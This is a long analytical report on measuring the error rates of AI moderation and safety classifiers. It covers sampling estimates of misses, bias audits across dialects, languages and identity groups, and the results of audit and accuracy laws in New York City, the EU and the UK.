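Even where a harm leaves good records, an operator cannot observe what would have happened if a blocked request had been answered, a problem known as selective labels. A person whose request for help with a poison was blocked may have been a novelist, may have lost interest or may have found the information elsewhere. A reviewer can judge whether the request broke the rules, but not whether blocking it prevented an injury.

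The operator rarely checks whether harm followed from a request that the classifier allowed. Reviewers mostly see what the classifier flags and what users report, so they will probably miss a polite scam that the classifier allows and the victim doesn't recognize. If the operator then retrains the classifier on reviewed cases, the classifier may never learn to detect that scam.

Range restriction in hiring is a milder version of this problem. An employer at least sees how the people it hired perform, while the operator of an AI classifier often doesn't see what happens after the classifier allows or blocks a request.

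### Estimating the misses

An operator can estimate how many harmful messages its classifier misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million messages and flags 10,000, and reviewers judge 6,000 of those to be harmful. The reviewers then read 20,000 random messages from the 9.99 million it passed and find 4 harmful ones.

estimated misses = 9,990,000 × 4 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2,000

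estimated detection rate = 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 2,000) = 75%

The estimated detection rate is very uncertain because reviewers found only 4 missed messages. They could plausibly have found 4 by chance if the true average were anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2 per 20,000 messages. That range corresponds to about 540 to 5,100 misses, so the 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 54% to 92%.

A sample ten times as large, with 40 harmful messages, would narrow the interval to about 69% to 81%, but one person reading a message a minute would need more than a year and a half to get through it. Even if the smaller sample contained no harmful messages, up to about 1,500 misses would still be plausible.

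The estimate is also very sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If they mislabel one harmless message in 10,000 as harmful, about 2 of the 4 messages they found are probably errors. Correcting for this lowers the estimated misses to about 1,000 and raises the detection rate to 86%. Judgments in this area aren't that consistent. OpenAI found that mental health clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

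Most importantly, the 75% is still based on reviewers' labels rather than injuries. Perhaps 20 of the roughly 8,000 harmful messages came before someone was hurt, and the estimate would be the same whether the classifier caught all 20 or none.

### Ways to get better evidence

**Stratified sampling** means reviewing some kinds of messages more heavily than others and then weighting the results. In the example above, suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 misses are among 90,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 3,000 of those messages and 17,000 of the rest, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 1,000 misses to about 580, with no extra reading. But the 17,000 would probably include at most one or two harmful messages, so the method is weakest for harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

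**Linking to incident reports** means checking whether an operator's classifier flagged the conversations of people known to have been injured or defrauded. If it missed 30 of 100 such cases, the miss rate would be 30%, with an interval of about 22% to 40%. This estimate would be more precise than the one from the 20,000 random messages, and it would be based on real harm.

Health systems can already link records like this. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* used linked administrative data on people receiving opioid treatment in New South Wales, Australia, to predict self-harm within 30 days. The model flagged 69% of cases and correctly left 84% of the others unflagged. An AI company doesn't usually have its users' health records, and many users would reasonably object if it did. An independent body could match the records and give the company only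 totals.

Linked cases are also biased, because prevented injuries are not recorded. In a hypothetical group of 100 users who would all hurt themselves without help, the classifier flags 75, and the response prevents 25 of those injuries. The records then contain 75 injuries, 25 of them to users the classifier missed, so the miss rate appears to be 33% when it is 25%. Cases that reach a court or a newspaper are probably even less representative.

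**Staggered threshold changes**, in which some regions get a stricter threshold before others, can show whether using a classifier reduces harm. The number of people this requires depends on how common the harm is. Using the yearly rates in Spittal and colleagues' paper, and aiming for an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

| Outcome | Reduction to detect | People needed in each group for a year |
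|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (1.5% a year) | 10% | About 98,000 |
| Suicide (0.01% a year) | 10% | About 15 million |
| Suicide (0.01% a year) | 1% | About 1.6 billion |

The last row may be the most realistic for suicide, because a classifier can help only people who mention their distress to the chatbot. Non-fatal self-harm is a much more practical outcome, though the veterans' program suggests that an effect on attempts may not extend to deaths.

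Bao and Liu (2025) point out in *Beyond Takedowns* that moderation changes what people create, because they anticipate the rules. If one region adopts a stricter threshold, scammers may reword their messages or move to another platform. Harm would then fall in that region and rise elsewhere, and a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

**Near-miss records** cover cases where harm almost happened, such as a bank recalling a payment just in time or a relative finding a worrying chat. Near misses outnumber injuries, and the records often show how the classifier failed. But a near miss is recorded only if someone notices and reports it, so a rising count may mean more danger or just better reporting. This makes the records more useful for finding faults in the classifier than for calculating its miss rate.

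The cleanest solution to selective labels would be to switch off protection for a random group of users and count the resulting harms. This can be acceptable for small payments, because a bank can let a few suspicious ones through and refund the losses. It is unacceptable for severe harms, because the operator would expect some people to be injured, couldn't compensate anyone who died, and couldn't get consent from the victims of someone else's attack. Hong and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, gave informed consent and worked with a harmless task.

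The argument is less clear for a measure whose benefit nobody has shown, such as a helpline banner. An operator can still learn a good deal by randomly assigning users to two forms of help.

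## Audits of classifier errors across languages, dialects and identity groups

An employer that compares selection rates knows whose group to count because each application belongs to one applicant, whereas a message can involve several people. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) draws this contrast with hiring. A post has an author and an audience, and it's often about some other person or group. Each has a different interest in how a moderation system treats the post.

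An auditor can therefore group the same messages in several ways:

- **By writer.** A false positive burdens the writer, who loses a post or doesn't get an answer.
- **By target.** A miss usually burdens the person or group that the message attacks. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, treat protection from abuse as a good that moderation hands out, so unequal miss rates are a question of fair distribution.
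- **By language.** Writers, targets and readers often share a language, so both kinds of error can fall on one community.

The exceptions include suicide risk, where the writer is the one in danger, and requests for help with a weapon, where the possible victims may not belong to any particular group.

Grouping messages by author rather than by target can reverse which group has the higher error rate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a classifier misses 30% of the harmful messages written by members of group A and 10% of those written by members of group B, and that each group directs most of its abuse at the other. The miss rate is then higher for messages written by group A, but also higher for messages aimed at group B.

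| Harmful messages | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A, targeting A | 20 | 6 |
| Written by A, targeting B | 80 | 24 |
| Written by B, targeting A | 80 | 8 |
| Written by B, targeting B | 20 | 2 |

The miss rate by writer is 30% for group A and 10% for group B, but by target it is 14% for A and 26% for B. An auditor who looked only at writers might conclude from B's low miss rate that the classifier protects members of B well, when it protects them less well than members of A.

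### An early audit of race and dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) grouped tweets by the writer's dialect to compare a classifier's errors. The classifier, trained on a widely used set of about 25,000 labeled tweets, labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. It failed to flag 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in the white-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

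The classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so a single accuracy figure would have suggested that it served Black users better. Its low miss rate doesn't show that it protected them, either, because the study didn't group tweets by target. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar over-flagging with five datasets and warned that such systems may discriminate against the groups most often targeted by abuse.

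Part of the problem was in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked paid raters whether 1,351 tweets could offend someone. Raters who saw only the text said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for other raters who were also told each tweet's dialect. If raters judge one dialect more harshly, an audit that treats their labels as the truth will count some false positives as correct flags and underestimate the gap between dialects.

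These classifiers are now obsolete, but labels are still a problem. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, recommends that datasets keep each rater's judgment. A majority label hides which comments raters disagreed on, and scoring a classifier against it counts agreement with the minority of raters as an error.

### Differences between languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison across languages. They took their test cases from HateCheck, a public set of short statements for testing hate speech detectors, and from its multilingual version. For each of eleven languages, they used about 140 hateful statements without slurs or insults and about 900 harmless ones that resemble hate, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. They tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a moderation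 model trained in 17 languages. The table shows some results for the two largest models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Of the eleven languages, Hindi has the fewest false positives and the most misses under both models, so an audit of false positives alone would be misleading for Hindi. PolyGuard has more false positives in Arabic than in any other language, and more misses than in any language except Hindi.

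Better models widened the differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless look-alike; guessing would get 50%. Across nine languages, the average rose from 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. An operator that checked only the average after upgrading would see a clear improvement and miss that speakers of Arabic and Hindi, the two worst-served languages, had gained almost nothing.

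A fixed threshold can also be unfair by accident. The toxicity classifier scored the typical harmless Portuguese case at 0.83 and the typical harmless French case at 0.03, so using a threshold of 0.5 for every language made it much stricter in Portuguese.

The finding that 51 of the 55 combinations fell short of native speakers should be read with caution. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where the raters called 55% of the "harmless" cases hateful, so the human standard there was low. The guard models are also meant to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behavior online. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior advisor. They tested none of its products, and they published their code and the result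 for every case, but the company would benefit if the field adopted their view that moderation should look at behavior instead of words.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used real posts in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* to measure how well a platform protects people in practice, which short test statements can't show. They collected every public tweet from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers then labeled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages. The best available classifiers did worst in the non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, despite the resources available for English.

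The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and human moderators review the highest-ranked ones. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, English, French and German users saw meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese stayed effectively unmoderated. Yet in the HateCheck results, the newer models handled Spanish about as well as English. A classifier can work well in a language whose speakers still get little protection, because the company employs too few people to act on its flags. An audit should therefore report the number of reviewers for each language alongside the error rates.

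Twitter's actual removals were more even across languages, but five months later it had removed only about 20% of the hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that removal depended on language, though they could have detected only large differences. A platform that missed 80% of hate in every language would satisfy a rule that required only equal miss rates.

### English dialects and image filters

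In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 4,616 requests in standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. They ran the 23,080 rewritten requests through two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service. The rates below follow from their results.

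| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 16% | 63% | 70% |
| African American | 32% | 48% | 73% |
| Chicano | 44% | 55% | 72% |
| Singaporean | 21% | 58% | 71% |
| Indian | 16% | 65% | 70% |
| Jamaican | 8% | 58% | 75% |

The filters erred in different directions. NSFW-T flagged harmless requests in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same requests in standard English, but flagged those in Jamaican English half as often. No single claim about dialect bias fits these results, so an auditor has to test each filter on each dialect.

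To test whether the filters were only reacting to unusual text, the researchers added random typos to the standard requests until a language model rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so something about the dialects themselves was triggering the filter.

LatentGuard missed a smaller share of harmful requests in four of the five dialects than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although the filter is supposed to flag harmful requests. They also conclude that the filters protect dialect speakers less, but the table groups requests by writer, and a person who asks for a violent image isn't usually the one the filter is meant to protect. The false positives clearly burden dialect speakers, but the study didn't measure who sees the images, so we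 can't tell from it whether the misses do too.

Adding a small amount of dialect data to training appears to remove most of the difference in false-positive rates. When the researchers trained a filter only on standard English, its rates for standard English and the dialects differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. Once dialects made up 1% of the training examples, the difference fell below 0.2 points. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the same program wrote the dialect requests for training and testing. No native speaker checked the requests, and the researchers don't claim that they represent how any community talks.

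### Groups that a message mentions or attacks

People attack different groups in different words, which complicates audits that group messages by target. If a classifier misses more hate against women than against Muslims, the hate against women may simply be subtler.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) removed this difference by changing only the name of the group. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with the name of one of seven groups at a time: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They asked four language models from Chinese companies to label every sentence. All four were more than 95% accurate on HateCheck, averaged over hateful and harmless cases.

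Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed roughly 9% of hateful statements about women and 1% of the same statements about the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek Flash's gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught it for at least one other group. Hy4 would still easily pass a four-fifths rule applied to detection rates, because its rate for women (about 91%) is more than nine-tenths of its rate for the other groups (about 99%).

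The researchers gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women narrowed slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model evidently treated the list as complete. Operators that write policies for classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard should probably test the effect of each list of protected groups before using it.

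The gaps in false positives mostly disappeared when the groups were compared on identical sentences. Another of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, originally flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, its excess false-positive rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups but not others.

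This correction is reasonable for the people a sentence targets, but it leaves a real burden on writers uncounted. People who use a reclaimed slur among friends usually belong to the group it once insulted, and the classifier still flags them. Wang and Song acknowledge this burden, but their method can't measure how it is distributed, because these sentences don't have an equivalent for every group. Testing identical sentences is therefore better suited to measuring misses than false positives.

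Older research found much larger differences in false positives. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that its models labeled 3% of harmless posts mentioning Buddhists as hate, and all of those mentioning bisexual people. False positives and false negatives were both more common for groups that people stereotype as cold and incompetent.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary web text instead of test sentences to audit four pretraining filters, which remove text before a model learns from it, and three safety classifiers. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. The other two safety classifiers showed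 the same pattern.

These flag rates include correct flags as well as errors, and the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. Women may appear more often than men in pornographic advertising, which would make a higher flag rate for sentences that mention women partly correct. In the most extreme result, a blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, so many of those sentences may have come from similar pages.

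Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. That figure is weak evidence about live traffic, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether a chatbot should answer a message. Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass and don't report the students' decisions by identity group, so the annotation can't show whether false positives were more common for women.

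A classifier can flag mentions of women more often and still miss more hate against them. It may give high scores to sexual vocabulary, which often appears near the word "women", and low scores to plain hostility, which contains no suspicious words. Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection generally share a cause of this kind. The results on over-flagging and missed hate come from different systems and very different text, so they don't prove a shared cause.

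### Why the largest gap overstates inequality

Many audits report the difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups. This number is easy to understand, but it tends to overstate the true gap, especially when the groups are small. Measured error rates are partly due to chance, so an auditor who picks the highest and lowest tends to pick a group whose rate was raised by chance and one whose rate was lowered by it.

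Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in every language, so the true gap between languages is zero. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest measured error rates.

| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

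A legal limit on the largest gap would therefore penalize an operator for testing more languages. The operator could avoid the penalty by leaving out languages with few speakers, who most need the test.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common measures of inequality between groups have this fault. The variance is the easiest to correct, because its bias has a simple formula:

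expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

If the true miss rate is 10% and each group has 100 cases, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100, or 0.0009. Measured rates will then typically differ from the true rate by about 3 percentage points, even if the classifier treats every group alike. An auditor can estimate this sampling variance and subtract it from the variance between the groups' measured rates. On a standard income dataset, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues made this correction.

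The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around the largest gap, doesn't solve the problem. It resamples the data many times and recalculates the gap each time, but the largest gap can never be negative, and resampling adds more noise. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the nominal 95% interval never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

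A better method is to reassign the results to languages at random, calculate the largest gap, and repeat this thousands of times to learn how big a gap chance alone produces. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points and chance would produce about 23.5, so the differences between languages are real. The gap in false positives was 11.2 points and chance would produce 11.6, so those differences may be noise. The chance figure for missed hate is so high because the hateful cases in each language come from only about 20 templates, and the classifier tends to catch or miss cases from the same template together.

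PolyGuard showed the same pattern, which agrees with Wang and Song's finding that gaps in misses held up better under a strict test than gaps in false positives. Both studies used versions of HateCheck, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The keyword list, the toxicity classifier and the image filter NSFW-T did have false-positive gaps well beyond chance. Newer models based on large language models may have become more even in what they wrongly flag while remaining uneven in what they miss. If so, an audit that covers only false positives now leaves out the larger problem.

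Small samples can also hide a real gap. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips, most of them in Vietnamese or English. It wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless English clips (8.7%) and 2 of 12 harmless clips in which the software couldn't identify a language (16.7%). That 8-point gap wasn't close to statistically significant, and neither were any of the other comparisons. Subasi and Chudziak calculated that the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

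Subasi and Chudziak therefore don't conclude that the classifier is fair. They found a significant difference earlier in the process, where they could use all 790 clips. The system processes only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text, and Vietnamese words break into more pieces than English ones. That limit covered a median of 57% of the text in a Vietnamese clip and 76% in an English one. Nobody has shown that this changes the classifier's decisions, but an operator could raise the limit without waiting for proof. Checks like this take little effort and don't require finding hundreds of harmful cases in a small language.

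### When operators don't know their users' groups

Unlike employers, most platforms and chatbot companies don't ask people for their race and sex. Even location is often missing. Only about a quarter of the users in the Twitter study gave one, so Tonneau and colleagues report their main results by language.

In *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), the usual method of guessing race, from surnames and addresses, scored above 0.9 for most groups on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It did worst for the two smallest groups, scoring 0.61 and 0.77, and these are the groups about which an auditor already has the least data.

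Wrong guesses about group membership usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true miss rates are 10% and 30% in two groups of equal size, and the auditor misassigns a random fifth of each group's cases to the other group. The measured rates will be 14% and 26%, so the gap will appear to be 12 points instead of 20. If the mistakes aren't random, the measured gap can be too large or too small. The study recommends recalculating the gap under a range of assumptions about how accurate the guesses are, but for the smallest groups the range of results may be too wide to be useful.

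Dialect is a poor stand-in for race. Many Black Americans don't write in African American English, and some people who do aren't Black. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's estimated dialect and its writer's self-reported race, using data from another team that had asked 4,132 survey participants for their race and Twitter names. An operator could similarly invite a sample of users to give their race and account names to an independent auditor. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the auditor wouldn't have to infer race from dialect.

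The target's group is sometimes easier to establish, because hateful messages often name it. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) uses datasets in which people labeled the target from the text, and compares each target group's miss and false-positive rates with the overall rates. One post can attack several groups, so an auditor should count it for each. Labeling from the text fails for scams and grooming, where the text rarely identifies the victim. Most of the evidence about unequal misses concerns hate speech.

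Language is the most practical substitute because an operator can see it in the message, and Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require results by language. But these results can't show differences between people who share a language, such as Black and white Americans or women and men. The study of Arabic sexism found that pooling dialects hid differences between them. Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation service caught 32% of harmful requests in standard German and 24% in Bavarian, a difference that a single row for German would also hide.

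Automatic language detection also could not confidently identify the language of 9% of the TikTok clips, and people who mix languages or write Hindi in Latin letters are easy to misclassify. Subasi and Chudziak kept the unidentified clips as a separate group, which is a sensible rule for any audit. Dropping such content would exclude users whose language the software can't recognize, and the classifier may well serve those users worst.

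## What laws requiring audits and accuracy figures have produced

New York City requires audits of hiring software to compare selection rates across groups. Its law takes this comparison from the Guidelines but leaves out the duty to validate. The European Union and the United Kingdom have rules on the accuracy of automated moderation and age checks, and California regulates how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users. New York's law is the closest to the Guidelines, and researchers have studied its results in detail.

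### New York City's audit rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

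Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as under the Guidelines. They must also compare combined groups, such as Hispanic women and white men, which the Guidelines don't require. The city takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal workforce report that the EEOC has proposed ending. The federal retreat from disparate impact could therefore force the city to write its own list of categories.

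Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must change it, drop it or justify it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that Local Law 144 requires no specific action based on an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also does not require employers to show that their tools predict job performance, so a program that scored applicants at random would do well in the audit if the sample were large enough.

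The city's own worked example shows how little a low ratio can matter. In a sample of 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, so it is weak evidence about the tool. The rule also lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could publish the same audit with every ratio above 0.8.

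If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this comparison can be misleading. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in two groups of equal size, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it picks about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, a ratio of 0.66. An audit of a safety classifier would have the same fault if it used a different threshold from the operator's.

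### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in late 2023 as job applicants would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, and the researchers checked their findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

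The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, and employers don't have to explain why they think they are exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

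Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping may protect applicants from a biased tool or return them to biased interviewers, and the law requires no data that would show which.

An employer may also have good reasons not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that, so the theoretical maximum is about $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help the plaintiffs. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published audits. They suggest that employers may be more likely to publish favorable results, but they can't confirm this without the unpublished audits.

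### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

This looks very different from nine ratios in 386, but much of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit that covers every group in the city's example has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8. The same tools can therefore pass on most ratios and still have a failure in about half of their audits.

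Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. For each group, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could change the selection rate if all of them belonged to that group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

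highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If an employer selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to be in a group, and another 50 applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 55%, the published ratio is 0.91, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.61.

On this assumption, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% leaves a lot of doubt about audits that employers and vendors often present as showing no problem.

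DCWP doesn't let auditors infer anyone's race or sex to fill these gaps. This avoids the errors of guessing from names and addresses, but the same rule for safety classifiers would leave most operators with almost no data on race.

Some audits measured very little. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where that data came from. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats anyone. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

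Even an audit that uses real data may not describe the employer that publishes it. Employers can pool their records, including records for different kinds of jobs, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own records. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, mostly for tools made by HireVue. A safety-classifier rule that accepted pooled audits would have the same problem.

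Companies still drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave a "pass" to tools for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

The yearly audit requirement also seems to have had mixed success. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but 2024 versions of only 13 of them. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results survive only if someone saved a copy.

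### Enforcement in New York City

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It asks complainants to name the tool and describe the suspected violation, which is hard for an applicant who never received a notice. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

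The Comptroller's staff also rechecked DCWP's reviews of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, and they found at least 17 potential ones in the same material. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP had found, DCWP missed 16 of them, or 94%. DLA Piper reports that DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

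Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, but enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. Levine is a former federal consumer protection official, and algorithmic decision-making is one of his priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

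### The EU's accuracy figures for moderation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, is a much closer precedent for safety classifiers. Under Article 15, companies that use automated moderation must publish its purposes, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Most small firms are exempt. Article 42 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

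The Act doesn't define accuracy or error, and the choice of definition can change the result greatly. In an invented example, users publish a million posts, of which 10,000 are harmful. A classifier removes 5,000 posts, 500 of them by mistake, and 100 of the people affected appeal and win.

| Possible meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | 100 of 5,000 | 2% |
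| Removals that were wrong | 500 of 5,000 | 10% |
| All decisions that were wrong | 6,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.6% |
| Harmful posts missed | 5,500 of 10,000 | 55% |

A company could truthfully call this classifier 98%, 90% or 99.4% accurate even though it missed more than half of the harmful posts. The first figure is the easiest to produce because the platform already records appeals. But many people don't appeal, and a scammer whose post stays up has no reason to. Appeals reveal some misses, because users can challenge a decision to leave up a post they reported, but they don't reveal harmful posts that nobody reported.

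A reader therefore can't work out a miss rate from an accuracy figure unless the platform also reviewed a random sample of the posts it left up, which the Act doesn't require. When platforms restrict content, they must also send a statement of reasons to the European Commission's public database. The database holds a huge number of decisions, but by design it contains nothing about the harmful posts that a classifier passed.

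The breakdown by language improves on a single average. The largest platforms must also say how many moderators they have for each official language, so a reader can see whether a language has both a weak classifier and few people to correct it. However, figures that cover only wrongful removals can hide a high miss rate, as Sabadin and colleagues found for Hindi. Hindi and Arabic, the worst-served languages in their tests, aren't official EU languages, so a platform can meet the requirement without reporting figures for Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak.

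The largest platforms must also assess their services' risks every year, including risks to public security, children and mental health, and take reasonable measures against them. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its duties. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. A platform can be fined for failing to publish its figures or to deal with a serious risk, but not for a high miss rate alone, because the rules set no maximum error rate.

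A separate provision of the Act may do more for measurement. It lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. With a random sample of posts, including ones the platform left up, they could estimate the miss rate themselves.

### British standards for age checks and detection tools

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography, and some others, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out four criteria in its guidance of January 2025:

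- Technical accuracy is how well the method determines a user's age in laboratory tests.
- Robustness is how well it works in real or unexpected conditions, such as poor lighting or a child trying to cheat.
- Reliability means that the results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness means that the method avoids or minimizes bias and discriminatory results.

Ofcom doesn't set a minimum score for any of these. The provider has to judge whether its method is good enough, and Ofcom can disagree. This suits fast-changing technology, but two providers may judge the same error rate very differently.

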